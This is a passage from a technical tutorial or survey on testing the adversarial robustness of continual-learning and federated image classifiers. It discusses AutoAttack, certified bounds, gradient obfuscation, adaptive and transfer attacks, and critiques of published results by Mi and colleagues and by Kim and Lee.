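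| MNIST, defence D | 99.35 | 99.10 | 94.16 | 95.26 | 90.86 | 90.85 |

The DLR attack and FAB each broke defence A completely, but a tester who relied on cross-entropy would have judged it almost perfectly robust. FAB had no effect on defence C, while Square Attack reduced its accuracy the most, despite using less information. Defence C's accuracy against all the attacks combined is lower than against any single attack because different attacks broke different images. For example, if one attack breaks images 1 to 6 out of ten and another breaks images 5 to 9, accuracy is 40% under the first, 50% under the second and 10% under both combined.

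Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench, a public leaderboard of more than 120 defended models. The leaderboard lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack beside its best known accuracy, which accounts for stronger attacks that other researchers have found.

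AutoAttack's standard settings also may not suit continual learners. The DLR loss requires at least three classes, and its targeted form requires at least four because it uses the fourth-highest logit. After the first task of Split CIFAR-10, a class-incremental model that adds outputs as it learns has only two classes, so the tester has to use another loss. After the last task of Split CIFAR-100, each input has 99 wrong classes, and the targeted attacks try only nine of them. If the attacker in the threat model aims at particular classes, as the marketplace seller does, the tester should target those classes.

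### Attacks and certificates

Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. A lower bound requires certificates. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no permitted change alters the answer for a given input. The share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have such a proof is its certified accuracy. Worst-case accuracy lies between the two measurements:

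$$A_{\text{certified}} \le A_{\text{worst}} \le A_{\text{robust}}$$

The first section's calculation that the four-pixel image is safe against any budget below 0.0375 is a certificate of this kind.

Deep networks are harder to certify. One approach calculates the range of values that each part of the network can take when the input varies within the budget. These ranges are often too wide. Suppose a network computes two intermediate values $a$ and $b$, both equal to the input $x$, and outputs $a - b + 0.05$, which is always 0.05. If $x$ lies between 0.45 and 0.55, a method that treats $a$ and $b$ separately can only conclude that the output is at least 0.45 − 0.55 + 0.05 = −0.05. The method therefore fails to certify a safe input, which is why certified accuracy can be lower than worst-case accuracy.

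The two bounds can be close. One MNIST model in Croce and Hein's comparison had a certified accuracy of 93.32% and an accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack, with a budget of 0.3 per pixel. Of the 10,000 test images, 9,332 were therefore provably safe, 604 were either already misclassified or broken by the attack, and 64 were undecided. The model's designers had reported 96.38% under their own weaker attack, which left 306 images undecided.

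Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, prefer proofs of robustness to attacks where both are possible, but they note that a proof covers only the specific inputs tested and that the available methods usually needed a network designed for them. A proof also depends on the model's weights, so a continual learner needs new proofs after every task and a federated model needs them after every round that changes it. Most tests of such models therefore report only the upper bound on robustness that an attack provides, and how tight that bound is depends on the quality of the attack.

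### Stored test sets and fresh attacks

A tester can save the altered images and reuse them on every version of a model, or generate new ones for each version. Reusing them takes less compute and gives every version identical inputs. But once the model's weights change, the saved images are a transfer attack from an old version rather than a white-box attack.

Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 40% of its adversarial test images in January. After the February update, it correctly classifies 58% of the same images, but a new attack on the updated model reduces its accuracy to 35%. Judged by the old images, robustness seems to have improved by 18 points, although its known upper bound has fallen by five. The update changed the weights enough that many of the old perturbations no longer work, but new ones work at least as well.

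Croce and Hein took this shortcut themselves with three variants of a randomised defence. They attacked JEM-0 and reused the images on JEM-1 and JEM-10, because they judged that the random part of the defence had little influence. Accuracy was 6.36% on JEM-0, 8.15% on JEM-1 and 9.92% on JEM-10. These results refute the 41.8% and 47.6% that the defence's designers had claimed for JEM-1 and JEM-10, but they don't show that JEM-10 is the most robust of the three, since the images may have transferred less well to it.

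A stored file is the right test for an attacker who holds an old version of the model, or who can't change an input after releasing it. Kim and Lee found that attacks from earlier versions often worked nearly as well as direct ones, so a stored file can still be dangerous. In a white-box test, the file is best used alongside a fresh attack. Any stored image that stays within the budget and fools the new model is an adversarial input for that model, so the tester can count an image as broken if either its stored or its fresh version succeeds. Adding the stored images can only bring the result closer to worst-case accuracy.

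Saving an altered image to an ordinary image file rounds its pixels, because these files store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Some CIFAR-10 studies use a budget of 0.031, which is 7.905 steps on this scale. Rounding a change of that size gives 8 steps, which exceeds the budget. Rounding may also undo the attack. The tester should either save unrounded values or recheck both the budget and the model's prediction after saving.

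Fresh attacks can take a lot of compute. Split CIFAR-100 has 1,000 test images in each of its ten tasks, and testing after each task on every task learned so far gives 55 combinations of model and task, or 55,000 attacks. PGD with 20 steps needs 1.1 million gradient steps for these. AutoAttack takes up to 1,900 gradient steps per image, plus 5,000 queries, so the total could exceed 100 million steps, although images that the model misclassifies early can be dropped. A tester without enough compute could run PGD on everything and AutoAttack on a random sample of images from each combination, and report the sample size with the result.

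With a federated model, the server can't generate adversarial inputs from the clients' private data, so it has to use a separate test set or ask the clients to run the attack on their own machines.

### Signs that an attack has failed

An attack that fails because of a programming error produces the same high accuracy as a strong defence. Carlini and colleagues list many comparisons that can distinguish the two cases. The table shows the most useful ones for continual and federated models.

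| Comparison | Result if the attack works | Likely fault otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| More steps against fewer | Accuracy falls, then levels off | Too few steps, or successes lost along the way |
| Many steps against one | Many steps give lower accuracy | A bad step size or misleading gradients |
| White-box against transfer and gradient-free attacks | White-box gives lower accuracy | Misleading gradients |
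| Large budget against small | Accuracy falls to zero | Misleading gradients or a programming error |
| Undefended model against defended | Accuracy on the undefended model is close to zero | The wrong loss or a programming error |
| Attack designed for the defence against a standard attack | The designed attack gives lower accuracy | The attack has the wrong target |

Running the attack for more steps should never raise the model's measured accuracy. If accuracy rises from 30% to 33% when the tester doubles the number of steps, the attack is probably finding adversarial images and then moving past them. Saving each image when it first fools the model fixes this. Accuracy should level off as the number of steps grows, but this doesn't prove that the attack has found every vulnerable image. In the one-pixel example above, PGD with a step size of 0.05 gives the same wrong result after 20 steps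 as after 1,000. The tester should therefore also vary the step size and the starting point.

A transfer attack should not do more damage than a white-box one, but averages can hide individual images where it does. Suppose a white-box attack breaks 700 of 1,000 images and a transfer attack breaks only 400, but the white-box attack failed on 60 of those 400. The white-box attack has missed at least 60 vulnerable images, and accuracy under the two attacks combined is 24% rather than 30%. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend comparing attacks image by image.

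A transfer attack normally requires training a substitute model. In continual learning, the tester can instead use any earlier version of the model, since each is closely related to the current one. In federated learning, the tester can use the global model from earlier rounds or other clients' personalised models. If an attack computed on version 3 damages version 5 more than an attack computed on version 5 itself, the direct attack needs to be fixed before the tester draws conclusions about the model.

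The large-budget comparison works because an attacker with a large enough budget can always succeed. If each pixel can change by half of the full brightness range, the attacker can turn every photograph into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can tell them apart. If a model still appears to classify 20% of images correctly at this budget, even though the attacker may choose a different change for each image, the attack is probably broken. A curve of accuracy against budget also shows whether the result at the chosen budget is typical or lies just before a steep drop.

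Finally, the attack must be adaptive, meaning that it is designed with knowledge of how the defence works. Carlini and colleagues see very limited value in non-adaptive tests, because the standard attacks come from work on older defences and may fail against a new one for accidental reasons. An adaptive evasion attack must account for every step between the input and the answer, such as a filter that rejects suspicious images. An attacker who poisons training also needs to know how the defence works, but uses that knowledge to design training data or model updates instead of test inputs.

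Passing all these comparisons doesn't guarantee that the attack is good. Carlini and colleagues warn readers not to follow their list mechanically, since a completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item.

### Gradient obfuscation

Several of these faults come from gradient obfuscation, also called gradient masking, in which the model's gradients give an attacker little useful information even though adversarial inputs still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined the problem in their 2018 paper "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security."

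Suppose a designer protects the four-pixel classifier by rounding every pixel to the nearest tenth before computing the score. A tiny change to a pixel usually makes no difference after rounding, so the gradient is zero, PGD leaves the image unchanged, and the classifier seems robust at any budget. But changing each pixel by 0.06 in the same directions as before gives (0.44, 0.46, 0.24, 0.66), which rounds to (0.4, 0.5, 0.2, 0.7) and scores −0.5. Without the rounding, the same change would have scored −0.18, so the defence made this image easier to misclassify.

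An adaptive attacker can keep the rounding when computing the model's output but ignore it when computing the gradient. The attacker can also use a substitute model without the rounding, or an attack that needs no gradients. If any of these succeeds where ordinary PGD fails, the original gradients were misleading.

Mi and colleagues, whose continual learner combines replay with adversarial training, claim that continual learning itself causes a form of gradient obfuscation. They argue that the learner overfits to the few old examples it has, which biases the gradients it uses to generate adversarial training images. As evidence, they measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of their continual models and those of a model trained on all tasks at once. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarities they plotted were roughly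 between 0.1 and 0.4, and were higher when the replay buffer was larger.

This shows that the two models have different gradients, but not that either model's gradients are misleading. For example, two linear classifiers with the weights (2, −1, 3, −2) and (2, 1, −1, 0) have gradients with a cosine similarity of zero, yet each model's gradient gives the best possible attack on that model. Obfuscation would also normally make measured robust accuracy too high, whereas Mi and colleagues use it to explain why their continual models scored lower than the jointly trained one. Both could be true if the gradients misled the attack used in training but not the attack used in the test. However, both attacks were forms of PGD, with ten steps in training and 20 in the test, so this would need separate evidence.

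A more direct test is to check whether other attacks beat PGD on the same model. On Split CIFAR-10, the class-incremental learner that combined plain replay with ordinary adversarial training had 17.86% accuracy under PGD and 16.94% under AutoAttack with 200 stored examples, and 27.28% and 26.69% with 5,120. AutoAttack includes a different loss and an attack that doesn't use gradients, so these small drops suggest that gradient obfuscation wasn't severe.

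A more troubling result appears in the paper's *Supplementary Materials*, which test replay combined with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, on Split CIFAR-10 with 200 stored examples. RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label and made up to 10,000 queries, left an accuracy of 7.55%. AutoAttack had left 15.53% in the class-incremental setting and 51.50% in the task-incremental setting. RayS has far less information than AutoAttack, so it should not leave half the accuracy. The supplement doesn't state the number of images or which setting RayS used. A small sample might explain part of the gap, but the setting can't, because AutoAttack left a higher accuracy in both. If the two attacks used comparable images, AutoAttack's 15.53% greatly overstates this model's robustness.

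The same paper's result for an undefended continual model should also be checked. Trained without replay or adversarial training, the network classified 19.66% of clean images correctly and 5.17% under PGD. It therefore kept about a quarter of its accuracy under a perturbation budget that reduced an undefended, jointly trained model from 91.81% to zero. A plausible explanation, which the paper doesn't test, is that a network trained last on just two classes becomes so confident about them that the cross-entropy gradient almost vanishes. Repeating the attack with the DLR loss would test this explanation.

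### An adaptive attack with the wrong target

Mi and colleagues combine replay and adversarial training with a rule for choosing which examples to store and with logit calibration, which subtracts a number from each class's logit during training. The number is larger for past classes than for current ones. Their adaptive attack applies the same subtraction to the logits while generating the adversarial images. The table compares this attack with the ordinary one, using the version of their method based on TRADES. All figures are percentages.

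| Dataset, stored examples and setting | Clean | PGD, ordinary | PGD, adaptive | AutoAttack, ordinary | AutoAttack, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-10, 200, class-incremental | 43.34 | 19.85 | 23.99 | 18.35 | 41.76 |
| Split CIFAR-10, 5,120, class-incremental | 39.80 | 23.07 | 27.50 | 21.98 | 35.29 |
| Split CIFAR-100, 500, class-incremental | 23.24 | 9.93 | 9.91 | 7.50 | 20.61 |
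| Split CIFAR-100, 2,000, class-incremental | 28.73 | 12.75 | 13.68 | 11.02 | 25.85 |
| Split CIFAR-10, 5,120, task-incremental | 86.48 | 69.25 | 65.59 | 69.38 | 60.69 |

In the class-incremental rows, the adaptive version of AutoAttack barely worked. In the first row, it lowered accuracy by 1.58 points, compared with 24.99 for the ordinary version. Mi and colleagues noticed that calibration weakened the attack and suggested that the attack had overfitted to the calibration. They still presented the results as evidence that their method resists adaptive attacks. By Carlini and colleagues' standard, the results show instead that the adaptive attack failed.

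A likely reason is that the adaptive attack targeted a calibrated version of the model that nobody would deploy. Mi and colleagues state in the preprint that the model doesn't calibrate its logits when it is in use. Suppose an image belongs to a past class with a logit of 2.0, and its closest rival is a current class with a logit of 1.5. If calibration subtracts 1.0 from the past class's logit and nothing from the current one's, the attack compares 1.0 with 1.5. It then treats the image as already misclassified and may leave it unchanged, although the deployed model still classifies it correctly. PGD would be less affected because it keeps raising the loss for all 20 steps, and its results did change less. This explanation is an inference from the published method and figures.

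A better adaptive attack would use the deployed model's own logits and exploit how calibration changed them. Training with a handicap on past classes probably raises the logits of those classes, so an attacker with an image from a recent class might do better to target a past class.

The attempt was still worthwhile because the adaptive attack reduced the task-incremental result in the last row of the table from 69.38% to 60.69%. Each figure is an upper bound, so the lowest one in each row is the best available estimate, whichever attack produced it.

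### When AutoAttack appears weaker than PGD

Another result in the same paper should have prompted a check. On Split CIFAR-100 with 500 stored examples, the task-incremental learner with ordinary adversarial training scored 17.35% under 20-step PGD and 19.56% under AutoAttack. With 2,000 stored examples and SCORE, another variant of adversarial training, the figures were 4.88% and 11.97%. AutoAttack should give the lower number, because it ran five times as many steps in each gradient attack and counted an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeded. Both anomalies appear unchanged in the preprint and in the version that Mi and colleagues published at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2025.

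Chance is not a reasonable explanation, because the standard deviations over three training runs were 0.08 and 0.10 points in the first case. The pattern is also consistent across the paper's main results on the two CIFAR datasets, which include 28 comparisons in each setting. AutoAttack gave the lower accuracy in all 28 class-incremental comparisons, as it should, but in only three of the 28 task-incremental ones.

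One possible cause is that the attack and the scoring use different sets of classes. A task-incremental model chooses only among the classes in the image's own task. Suppose the logits are 3.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "dog" and 2.9 for "horse", and that cats and dogs belong to one task and horses to another. An attack that uses all three classes can raise "horse" to 3.1 and count the image as misclassified. The scoring compares only "cat" and "dog", so it still counts the answer as correct. This mistake would weaken AutoAttack more than PGD if AutoAttack kept the first image that changed the answer among all classes while PGD continued to lower the correct class's logit.

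Some of the evidence fits this explanation. The problem appears almost entirely in the task-incremental setting, and it is larger when more classes lie outside the task. Accuracy was higher under AutoAttack than under PGD by an average of 0.05 points on Split CIFAR-10, where eight classes lie outside each task, and by 2.4 points on Split CIFAR-100, where 90 do. The targeted DLR loss needs four logits, but a Split CIFAR-10 task has only two classes. Unless Mi and colleagues modified AutoAttack or filled the other places with dummy values, it must have used logits from classes outside the task.

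The clean results allow a stricter test. In the first anomalous case, the model classified 52.71% of clean images correctly when given the task, but only 11.94% when choosing among all 100 classes. The difference, 40.77%, is the share of images it classified correctly only when given the task. To save time, attack programs often skip images the model already misclassifies. If AutoAttack had considered all 100 classes and skipped those images, it would have left them unaltered, and task-incremental accuracy could not have fallen below 40.77%, but the reported figure is 19.56%. In the SCORE case, the minimum would be 76.90 − 30.10 = 46.80%, but the reported figure is 11.97%.

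The adaptive attack provides more evidence about which classes the attack considered. Calibration shifts all the classes in one task by the same amount, so it should hardly affect an attack confined to that task but seriously disrupt one that considers every class, as it did in the class-incremental setting. When Mi and colleagues added calibration, accuracy under AutoAttack changed by less than 1.3 points in three of the four task-incremental tests, which suggests that the attack stayed within the task after all.

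The simplest version of the explanation, in which AutoAttack considered every class and skipped images that were already misclassified, is therefore ruled out. A version without skipping remains possible, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm it, and the cause could equally be an error in the evaluation code. Finding out would require rerunning both attacks on the saved models, using only the logits of each image's own task, and recording the result for every image. Until then, the lower figures of 17.35% and 4.88% are the ones to use, though they are only upper bounds because AutoAttack may have broken some of the images that survived PGD.

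## Testing a continual learner after every update

Every update changes a continual learner's weights, so a white-box test has to generate new adversarial inputs each time, for the old tasks as well as the new one. The results fill a triangular table with a row for each stage of training and a column for each task. The table below describes an imaginary learner with three tasks. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in percent.

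| Stage | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 90 / 50 | | |
| After task 2 | 74 / 30 | 88 / 48 | |
| After task 3 | 60 / 12 | 70 / 25 | 86 / 46 |

### Final average accuracy and forgetting

Let $a_i^t$ be the accuracy on task $i$ after training on task $t$, with $T$ tasks in all. Final average accuracy is the mean of the bottom row:

$$\text{FAA} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} a_i^T$$

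Forgetting is the average fall from a task's best earlier value to its final value:

$$F = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\Big(\max_{t<T} a_i^t - a_i^T\Big)$$

For the robust figures, the final average is (12 + 25 + 46) / 3 = 27.7. Task 1 fell from 50 to 12 and task 2 from 48 to 25, so forgetting is (38 + 23) / 2 = 30.5. Task 3 doesn't count towards forgetting because no training has followed it. The same calculations for the clean figures give a final average of 72 and forgetting of 24.

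Neither measure depends much on the middle row. If robust accuracy on task 1 had been 5% instead of 30% after the second task, the final average would still be 27.7 and forgetting would still be 30.5. But the model would have had almost no robustness to attacks on task 1 between the second and third updates. The tester should therefore publish the whole table, or at least the lowest robust accuracy on each task while the model was in use.

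Comparing the two figures in each cell helps explain a fall in robust accuracy. After the first task, the model recognised 90% of task 1's images, and 50% withstood the attack, or 56% of those recognised. The model still recognises 60% of the images, so if that share had stayed the same, robust accuracy would have ended at about 33%. Failure to recognise unaltered images therefore accounts for about 17 points of the 38-point fall. The other 21 points come from images that the model still recognises when unaltered but now misclassifies under attack.

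In the class-incremental setting, accuracy on an old task can also fall because the model has more classes to choose from. After the first task of Split CIFAR-10, it chooses between two classes, so a random guess is right half the time. After the fifth task it chooses among ten, and an attacker can aim for nine wrong answers instead of one. A tester can measure this effect by training a separate model on all the data up to each stage and attacking it in the same way. The rest of the drop in accuracy comes from learning the tasks in sequence.

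### Adversarial training with a replay buffer

Mi and colleagues report both measures for class-incremental learners on Split CIFAR-10, averaged over three training runs with ResNet-18, a standard image network. The robust figures below come from a 20-step PGD attack.

| Training | Clean final average | Clean forgetting | Robust final average | Robust forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No buffer, ordinary | 19.66 | 96.39 | 5.17 | 33.31 |
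| No buffer, adversarial | 19.34 | 91.93 | 15.65 | 69.71 |
| 200 stored examples, ordinary | 48.80 | 60.00 | 0.27 | 12.60 |
| 200 stored examples, adversarial | 28.18 | 80.58 | 17.86 | 69.58 |
| 5,120 stored examples, ordinary | 83.34 | 15.35 | 0.08 | 13.65 |
| 5,120 stored examples, adversarial | 61.88 | 37.72 | 27.28 | 41.66 |
| All tasks at once, ordinary | 91.81 | – | 0.00 | – |
| All tasks at once, adversarial | 79.33 | – | 50.93 | – |

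Learning the tasks in sequence with 200 stored examples gave about 33 points less robust accuracy and 51 points less clean accuracy than adversarial training on all tasks at once.

Adversarial training with a buffer of 200 examples left a robust accuracy of 17.86%, only 2.2 points above the 15.65% reached without a buffer. The network without a buffer forgot almost everything except the last two classes, which make up a fifth of the test images. Most of the robust accuracy with 200 examples could therefore also come from the last task. A table of robust accuracy on each task after each training stage would show whether it does.

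A model can only forget robustness that it once had, so a model that an attacker could always fool would have a perfect robust forgetting score of zero. Ordinary training with 200 examples scores 12.60, against 69.58 for adversarial training. The ordinary model's final robust accuracies average 0.27% over five tasks, so they add up to 1.35, and the first four tasks can average no more than 0.34%. Adding the 12.60 points of forgetting shows that the best earlier accuracies on those four tasks averaged at most 12.9%. The ordinary model had little robustness to begin with and lost at least 97% of it. The same calculation puts the adversarially trained model's average best accuracy between 69.6% and 91.9%. It lost at least three quarters of that but still ended with far more robustness than the ordinary model.

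The attack success rate can mislead in a similar way. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy gives roughly the share of correctly classified images that withstand the attack. For the adversarially trained models, that share is 81% without a buffer, 63% with 200 stored examples, 44% with 5,120 and 64% for joint training. The network without a buffer has the lowest attack success rate because it recognises little except the two classes it has just trained on. A continual learner's attack success rate should therefore be reported with its clean accuracy.

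Forgetting also depends on the setting. When Mi and colleagues told the adversarially trained learner with 200 examples which task each image came from, its robust forgetting was 36.89 instead of 69.58 and its final robust accuracy was 44.30%. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 20.62 points in the class-incremental setting and 8.40 in the task-incremental one. Mi and colleagues average these drops to 14.51 points, which is about 6 points away from the drop in either setting.

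Their own method, which adds logit calibration and selective storage, reduced robust forgetting from 64.95 to 30.78 when combined with TRADES and 200 stored examples. Final robust accuracy rose much less, from 15.72% to 19.85%. Part of the reduction in forgetting must have come from the model learning less robustness in the first place. A final average of 19.85% means that robust accuracy on the first four tasks averaged at most 24.8% at the end of training, so the best accuracies on those tasks averaged at most 24.8 + 30.8 = 55.6%. Without the method, they averaged at least 64.95%. The method therefore lowered them by at least 9.4 points, more than a quarter of the 34-point reduction in forgetting.

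Another replay method, X-DER, shows the same trade-off. With adversarial training and 200 examples, its robust forgetting was only 27.84, but its final robust accuracy was 16.82%, lower than plain replay's 17.86%. Mi and colleagues say that X-DER has difficulty learning new tasks. Reporting each task's accuracy immediately after training on it, alongside its final accuracy, would let readers tell whether low forgetting comes from good retention or from learning little in the first place.

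### Later defences

FLAIR, a later defence, is designed to preserve the model's behaviour around each image as well as its answers. Cho, Lee and Kim describe it in *Enhancing Robustness in Incremental Learning with Adversarial Training* (2023, published at AAAI 2025). They first combined existing continual-learning methods with adversarial training and found that the two often worked against each other. Many continual learners use distillation, which trains the new model to reproduce the previous model's outputs. Adversarial training on new classes lowers the scores of old ones, which distillation is meant to keep unchanged.

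FLAIR avoids this conflict by calculating the loss for a new task only over the new classes. It leaves the old classes' outputs to distillation, which uses the same adversarial images. FLAIR also compares how far the attack moves the outputs of the old and new models. For an image $x$ and a perturbation $\delta$, it encourages

$$f_t(x+\delta) - f_t(x) \approx f_{t-1}(x+\delta) - f_{t-1}(x)$$

The four-pixel classifier from the first section shows why this comparison is useful. It has the weights (2, −1, 3, −2) and gives its image a score of 0.3. Suppose an update changes the weights to (5, −4, 4, −3). The score is still 0.3, so a clean test would show no change. But the absolute weights now add up to 16 instead of 8, so an attack with a budget of 0.05 lowers the score by 0.8 instead of 0.4, and the largest safe budget falls from 0.0375 to 0.01875. FLAIR's penalty is based on comparing these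 two drops, so it would discourage the update.

FLAIR can only make this comparison on the images it has, which come from the new task and any replay buffer. Without a buffer, all of these images belong to classes the old model never learned. FLAIR then assumes that preserving the old model's behaviour around them will also protect the old classes.

Cho and colleagues report that FLAIR clearly outperforms the other combinations they tried. They also measure "gradient forgetting", the average distance between the final model's gradients and those of the model saved after each task:

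$$\text{GF} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_i}\big\|\nabla f_T(x) - \nabla f_i(x)\big\|_2$$

All their baselines had high values, which they interpret as a loss of flatness, meaning that small changes to an image now alter the loss more. But the formula measures how much the gradients have changed, not whether they have grown larger, so an update that made the model less sensitive would also raise the value. Gradient forgetting may help explain a fall in robust accuracy, but an attack is still needed to find out whether robust accuracy fell.

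Certificates are another way to track robustness from task to task. *SHIELD* (Krukowski, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025) combines a hypernetwork, which generates the weights of another network, with interval bound propagation, which calculates the range of outputs an attacker could cause. The paper reports certified robustness and better average accuracy under PGD and AutoAttack than earlier robust continual learners. With such a method, each cell of the task-by-stage table could contain two bounds on robust accuracy, with certified accuracy as the lower bound and accuracy under attack as the upper bound.

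Researchers use the same two measures for language models. In *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with three billion parameters on six text tasks. Their method, AdvCL, makes small adversarial changes to the numbers that represent the words during training. Compared with training on the tasks in sequence, it raised the final average on unaltered text from 55.21 to 56.64 and reduced forgetting from 3.42 to 1.50. The gain of 1.43 points is equivalent to about 17 of the 1,200 test examples (200 per task), and differences this small need repeated training runs to support a ranking. The average also mixes accuracy on four classification tasks with ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap between texts, on two writing tasks.

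### Attacks made with earlier versions

Generating a new attack after each update tests the model against an attacker with the newest weights. Kim and Lee instead tested models against an attacker with an older version, using the success rate defined in the section on threat models. They trained the replay methods iCaRL, GDumb, ER-ACE and ER-AML without adversarial training on Split MNIST, which had five stages of two classes each, and Split CIFAR-100, which had ten stages of ten classes each.

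At every stage, Kim and Lee attacked the current model and tried the resulting images on the final one. They used PGD, AutoAttack and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of the full permitted size. Each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on Split MNIST and 8/255 on Split CIFAR-100. The table shows some success rates on Split CIFAR-100, in percent. The direct attacks used the final model itself.

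| Method | Attack | Made after stage 1 | Made after stage 5 | Made after stage 9 | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | PGD | 70.2 | 79.6 | 85.7 | 89.1 |
| iCaRL | AutoAttack | 64.8 | 64.6 | 66.3 | 92.8 |
| GDumb | PGD | 70.6 | 71.7 | 98.0 | 94.4 |
| GDumb | AutoAttack | 11.0 | 53.3 | 72.7 | 96.8 |
| ER-ACE | PGD | 84.0 | 80.3 | 79.6 | 82.1 |
| ER-ACE | AutoAttack | 44.3 | 36.3 | 48.7 | 86.2 |
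| ER-AML | PGD | 73.6 | 71.9 | 73.7 | 78.3 |
| ER-AML | AutoAttack | 27.3 | 32.7 | 37.5 | 83.5 |

PGD images made on a model trained on only ten classes still fooled the final model 70% to 84% of the time, after nine updates had added 90 classes. An operator therefore can't assume that an update makes a leaked older version harmless.

Kim and Lee give two reasons why adversarial images made on one version of a model also fool the next. Successive versions have similar weights and internal representations, so an image is easy to push across a decision boundary in the same directions. The models also become more sensitive as they fit more classes. They support the second reason by reversing the attack on Split MNIST. PGD images made on iCaRL's fourth version fooled the fifth 94.1% of the time, while images made on the fifth fooled the fourth 84.3% of the time. Similarity alone can't explain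 this difference, because it is the same whichever version the images are made on.

### A test set that grows with the attacker's stage

Kim and Lee also conclude that later versions give the attacker better adversarial images. This conclusion is harder to establish because their test set changes with the version. They score an attack made after stage 1 only on images from the first task, but score a direct attack on images from every task.

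A small example shows how this can distort the comparison. The final model recognises 200 images from task 1 and 800 from task 2. A direct attack succeeds on 190 of the 200 and 560 of the 800, a success rate of 75%. An attack from the old version is scored only on the 200 images from task 1 and succeeds on 160 of them, a rate of 80%. On those same 200 images the direct attack succeeds 95% of the time, so it is the stronger attack there despite its lower overall rate.

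The effect can also create a trend. On Split MNIST, PGD's success rate against iCaRL rises steadily with the attacker's stage. This could happen even if the attacker gained nothing from newer versions and the same number of images withstood the attack at every stage. At stage 1, 22.6% of the recognised images withstand it. If the final model recognises the same number of images from every task, the denominator doubles at stage 2, so the survivors make up only 11.3%, and their share keeps falling at later stages.

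| Attacker's stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported success rate, % | 77.4 | 89.5 | 92.7 | 94.1 | 95.3 |
| Rate with a constant number of survivors, % | 77.4 | 88.7 | 92.5 | 94.4 | 95.5 |

The two rows differ by less than one percentage point throughout. The growing test set could therefore account for almost all of the rise, although the published rates can't show whether the same images withstood the attack each time. On Split CIFAR-100, iCaRL shows a similar rise, but ER-ACE and ER-AML show no steady trend under PGD.

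The solution is to score every attack on the same images. To compare attacks from all the versions, a tester is limited to first-task images that the final model recognises. To compare attacks from one old version with a direct attack, the tester can use images from every task that version had learned. Kim and Lee's correlation between model similarity and attack success needs the same correction, because they divide each transferred attack's success rate by a direct attack's rate measured on different images.

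FGSM images made after stage 9 fooled GDumb's final model 97.2% of the time, compared with 80.2% for a direct FGSM attack. The direct attack was also tested on the tenth task, but this difference is unlikely to explain the gap. For the direct attack to reach 97.2% on the first nine tasks, it would have to fail on every image from the tenth, and that task would have to supply 17.5% of the images that the final model recognises, although it has only 10% of the test images. More probably, the direct attack was weak and missed many images that could have been altered to fool the model.

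### Why AutoAttack transfers poorly

AutoAttack did more damage than PGD in every direct attack on Split CIFAR-100, but its images usually transferred much less well. For GDumb, images made with AutoAttack after stage 1 succeeded 11.0% of the time, compared with 70.6% for PGD. A tester who used only AutoAttack would have greatly underestimated the danger from that old version.

A likely reason is that the attacks stop at different points. Kim and Lee describe AutoAttack as returning the first adversarial image that succeeds, which may lie only just across the old model's boundary, whereas PGD keeps raising the loss until it has used all its steps. AutoAttack programs also often leave an image unchanged if the old model already misclassifies it, and the final model may classify that unchanged image correctly.

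In the four-pixel example, the old model's score starts at 0.3 and falls by 8 for each unit of change, so a change of 0.04 per pixel brings it to −0.02 and the attack can stop. Suppose the updated model gives the same image a score of 0.27, which falls by 6 per unit under the same change. A change of 0.04 leaves the score at 0.03, so the model still classifies the image correctly, but the full budget of 0.05 brings the score to −0.03.

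An attack that works well against the current model may be a poor choice for testing later ones. Transfer tests should include an attack that continues after its first success and uses the full budget.

### Suspicious results on Split MNIST

On Split MNIST, three of the four methods Kim and Lee tested appear surprisingly robust. Direct PGD attacks succeeded 12.7% of the time against GDumb, 14.9% against ER-ACE and 14.8% against ER-AML. AutoAttack succeeded 15.0%, 18.8% and 17.6% of the time, respectively. The networks had no defence, and the attacker could change every pixel by up to 30% of the full brightness range. On Split CIFAR-100, direct PGD and AutoAttack succeeded against the same methods 78% to 97% of the time.

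One-step FGSM did slightly better than 40-step PGD against GDumb and ER-ACE, which is a sign of a faulty attack. Kim and Lee set PGD's step size to the budget divided by the number of steps, which is 0.0075 on Split MNIST. A pixel then reaches the limit only if it moves in the same direction at all 40 steps, so PGD may often leave part of the budget unused. This step size can't explain AutoAttack's low success rate, because AutoAttack chooses its own step sizes.

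Another possible cause is the scale of the pixel values. Programs often subtract the average brightness from MNIST pixels and divide by the standard deviation, which is about 0.31. If the attack added 0.3 after this step, the change on the original scale was 0.3 × 0.31 ≈ 0.09. Kim and Lee don't say which scale they used. A wrong scale wouldn't by itself explain why direct attacks on iCaRL succeeded 95.3% of the time, but iCaRL, unlike the other methods, classifies images by comparing them with the average of each class.

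Two quick tests would help settle the matter. The tester could use the same program to attack an ordinary network trained on all ten digits, and could increase the budget to half the brightness range, where every model should fail. Until someone runs both tests, the Split MNIST results, including those from the reversed attacks that Kim and Lee use to argue that models become more fragile, are weak evidence. The Split CIFAR-100 results don't have this problem.

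Kim and Lee also tried the attacks on Split CIFAR-100 models defended with FLAIR, a version of FLAIR with more varied training images, and TABA, which trains on mixtures of images near the boundaries between classes. All three defences lowered the success rates, but FGSM images made after stage 9 still worked nearly 50% of the time. A defence designed to preserve robustness on the current model should therefore also be tested against attacks made with earlier versions of that model.

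### Adversarial inputs made to survive updates

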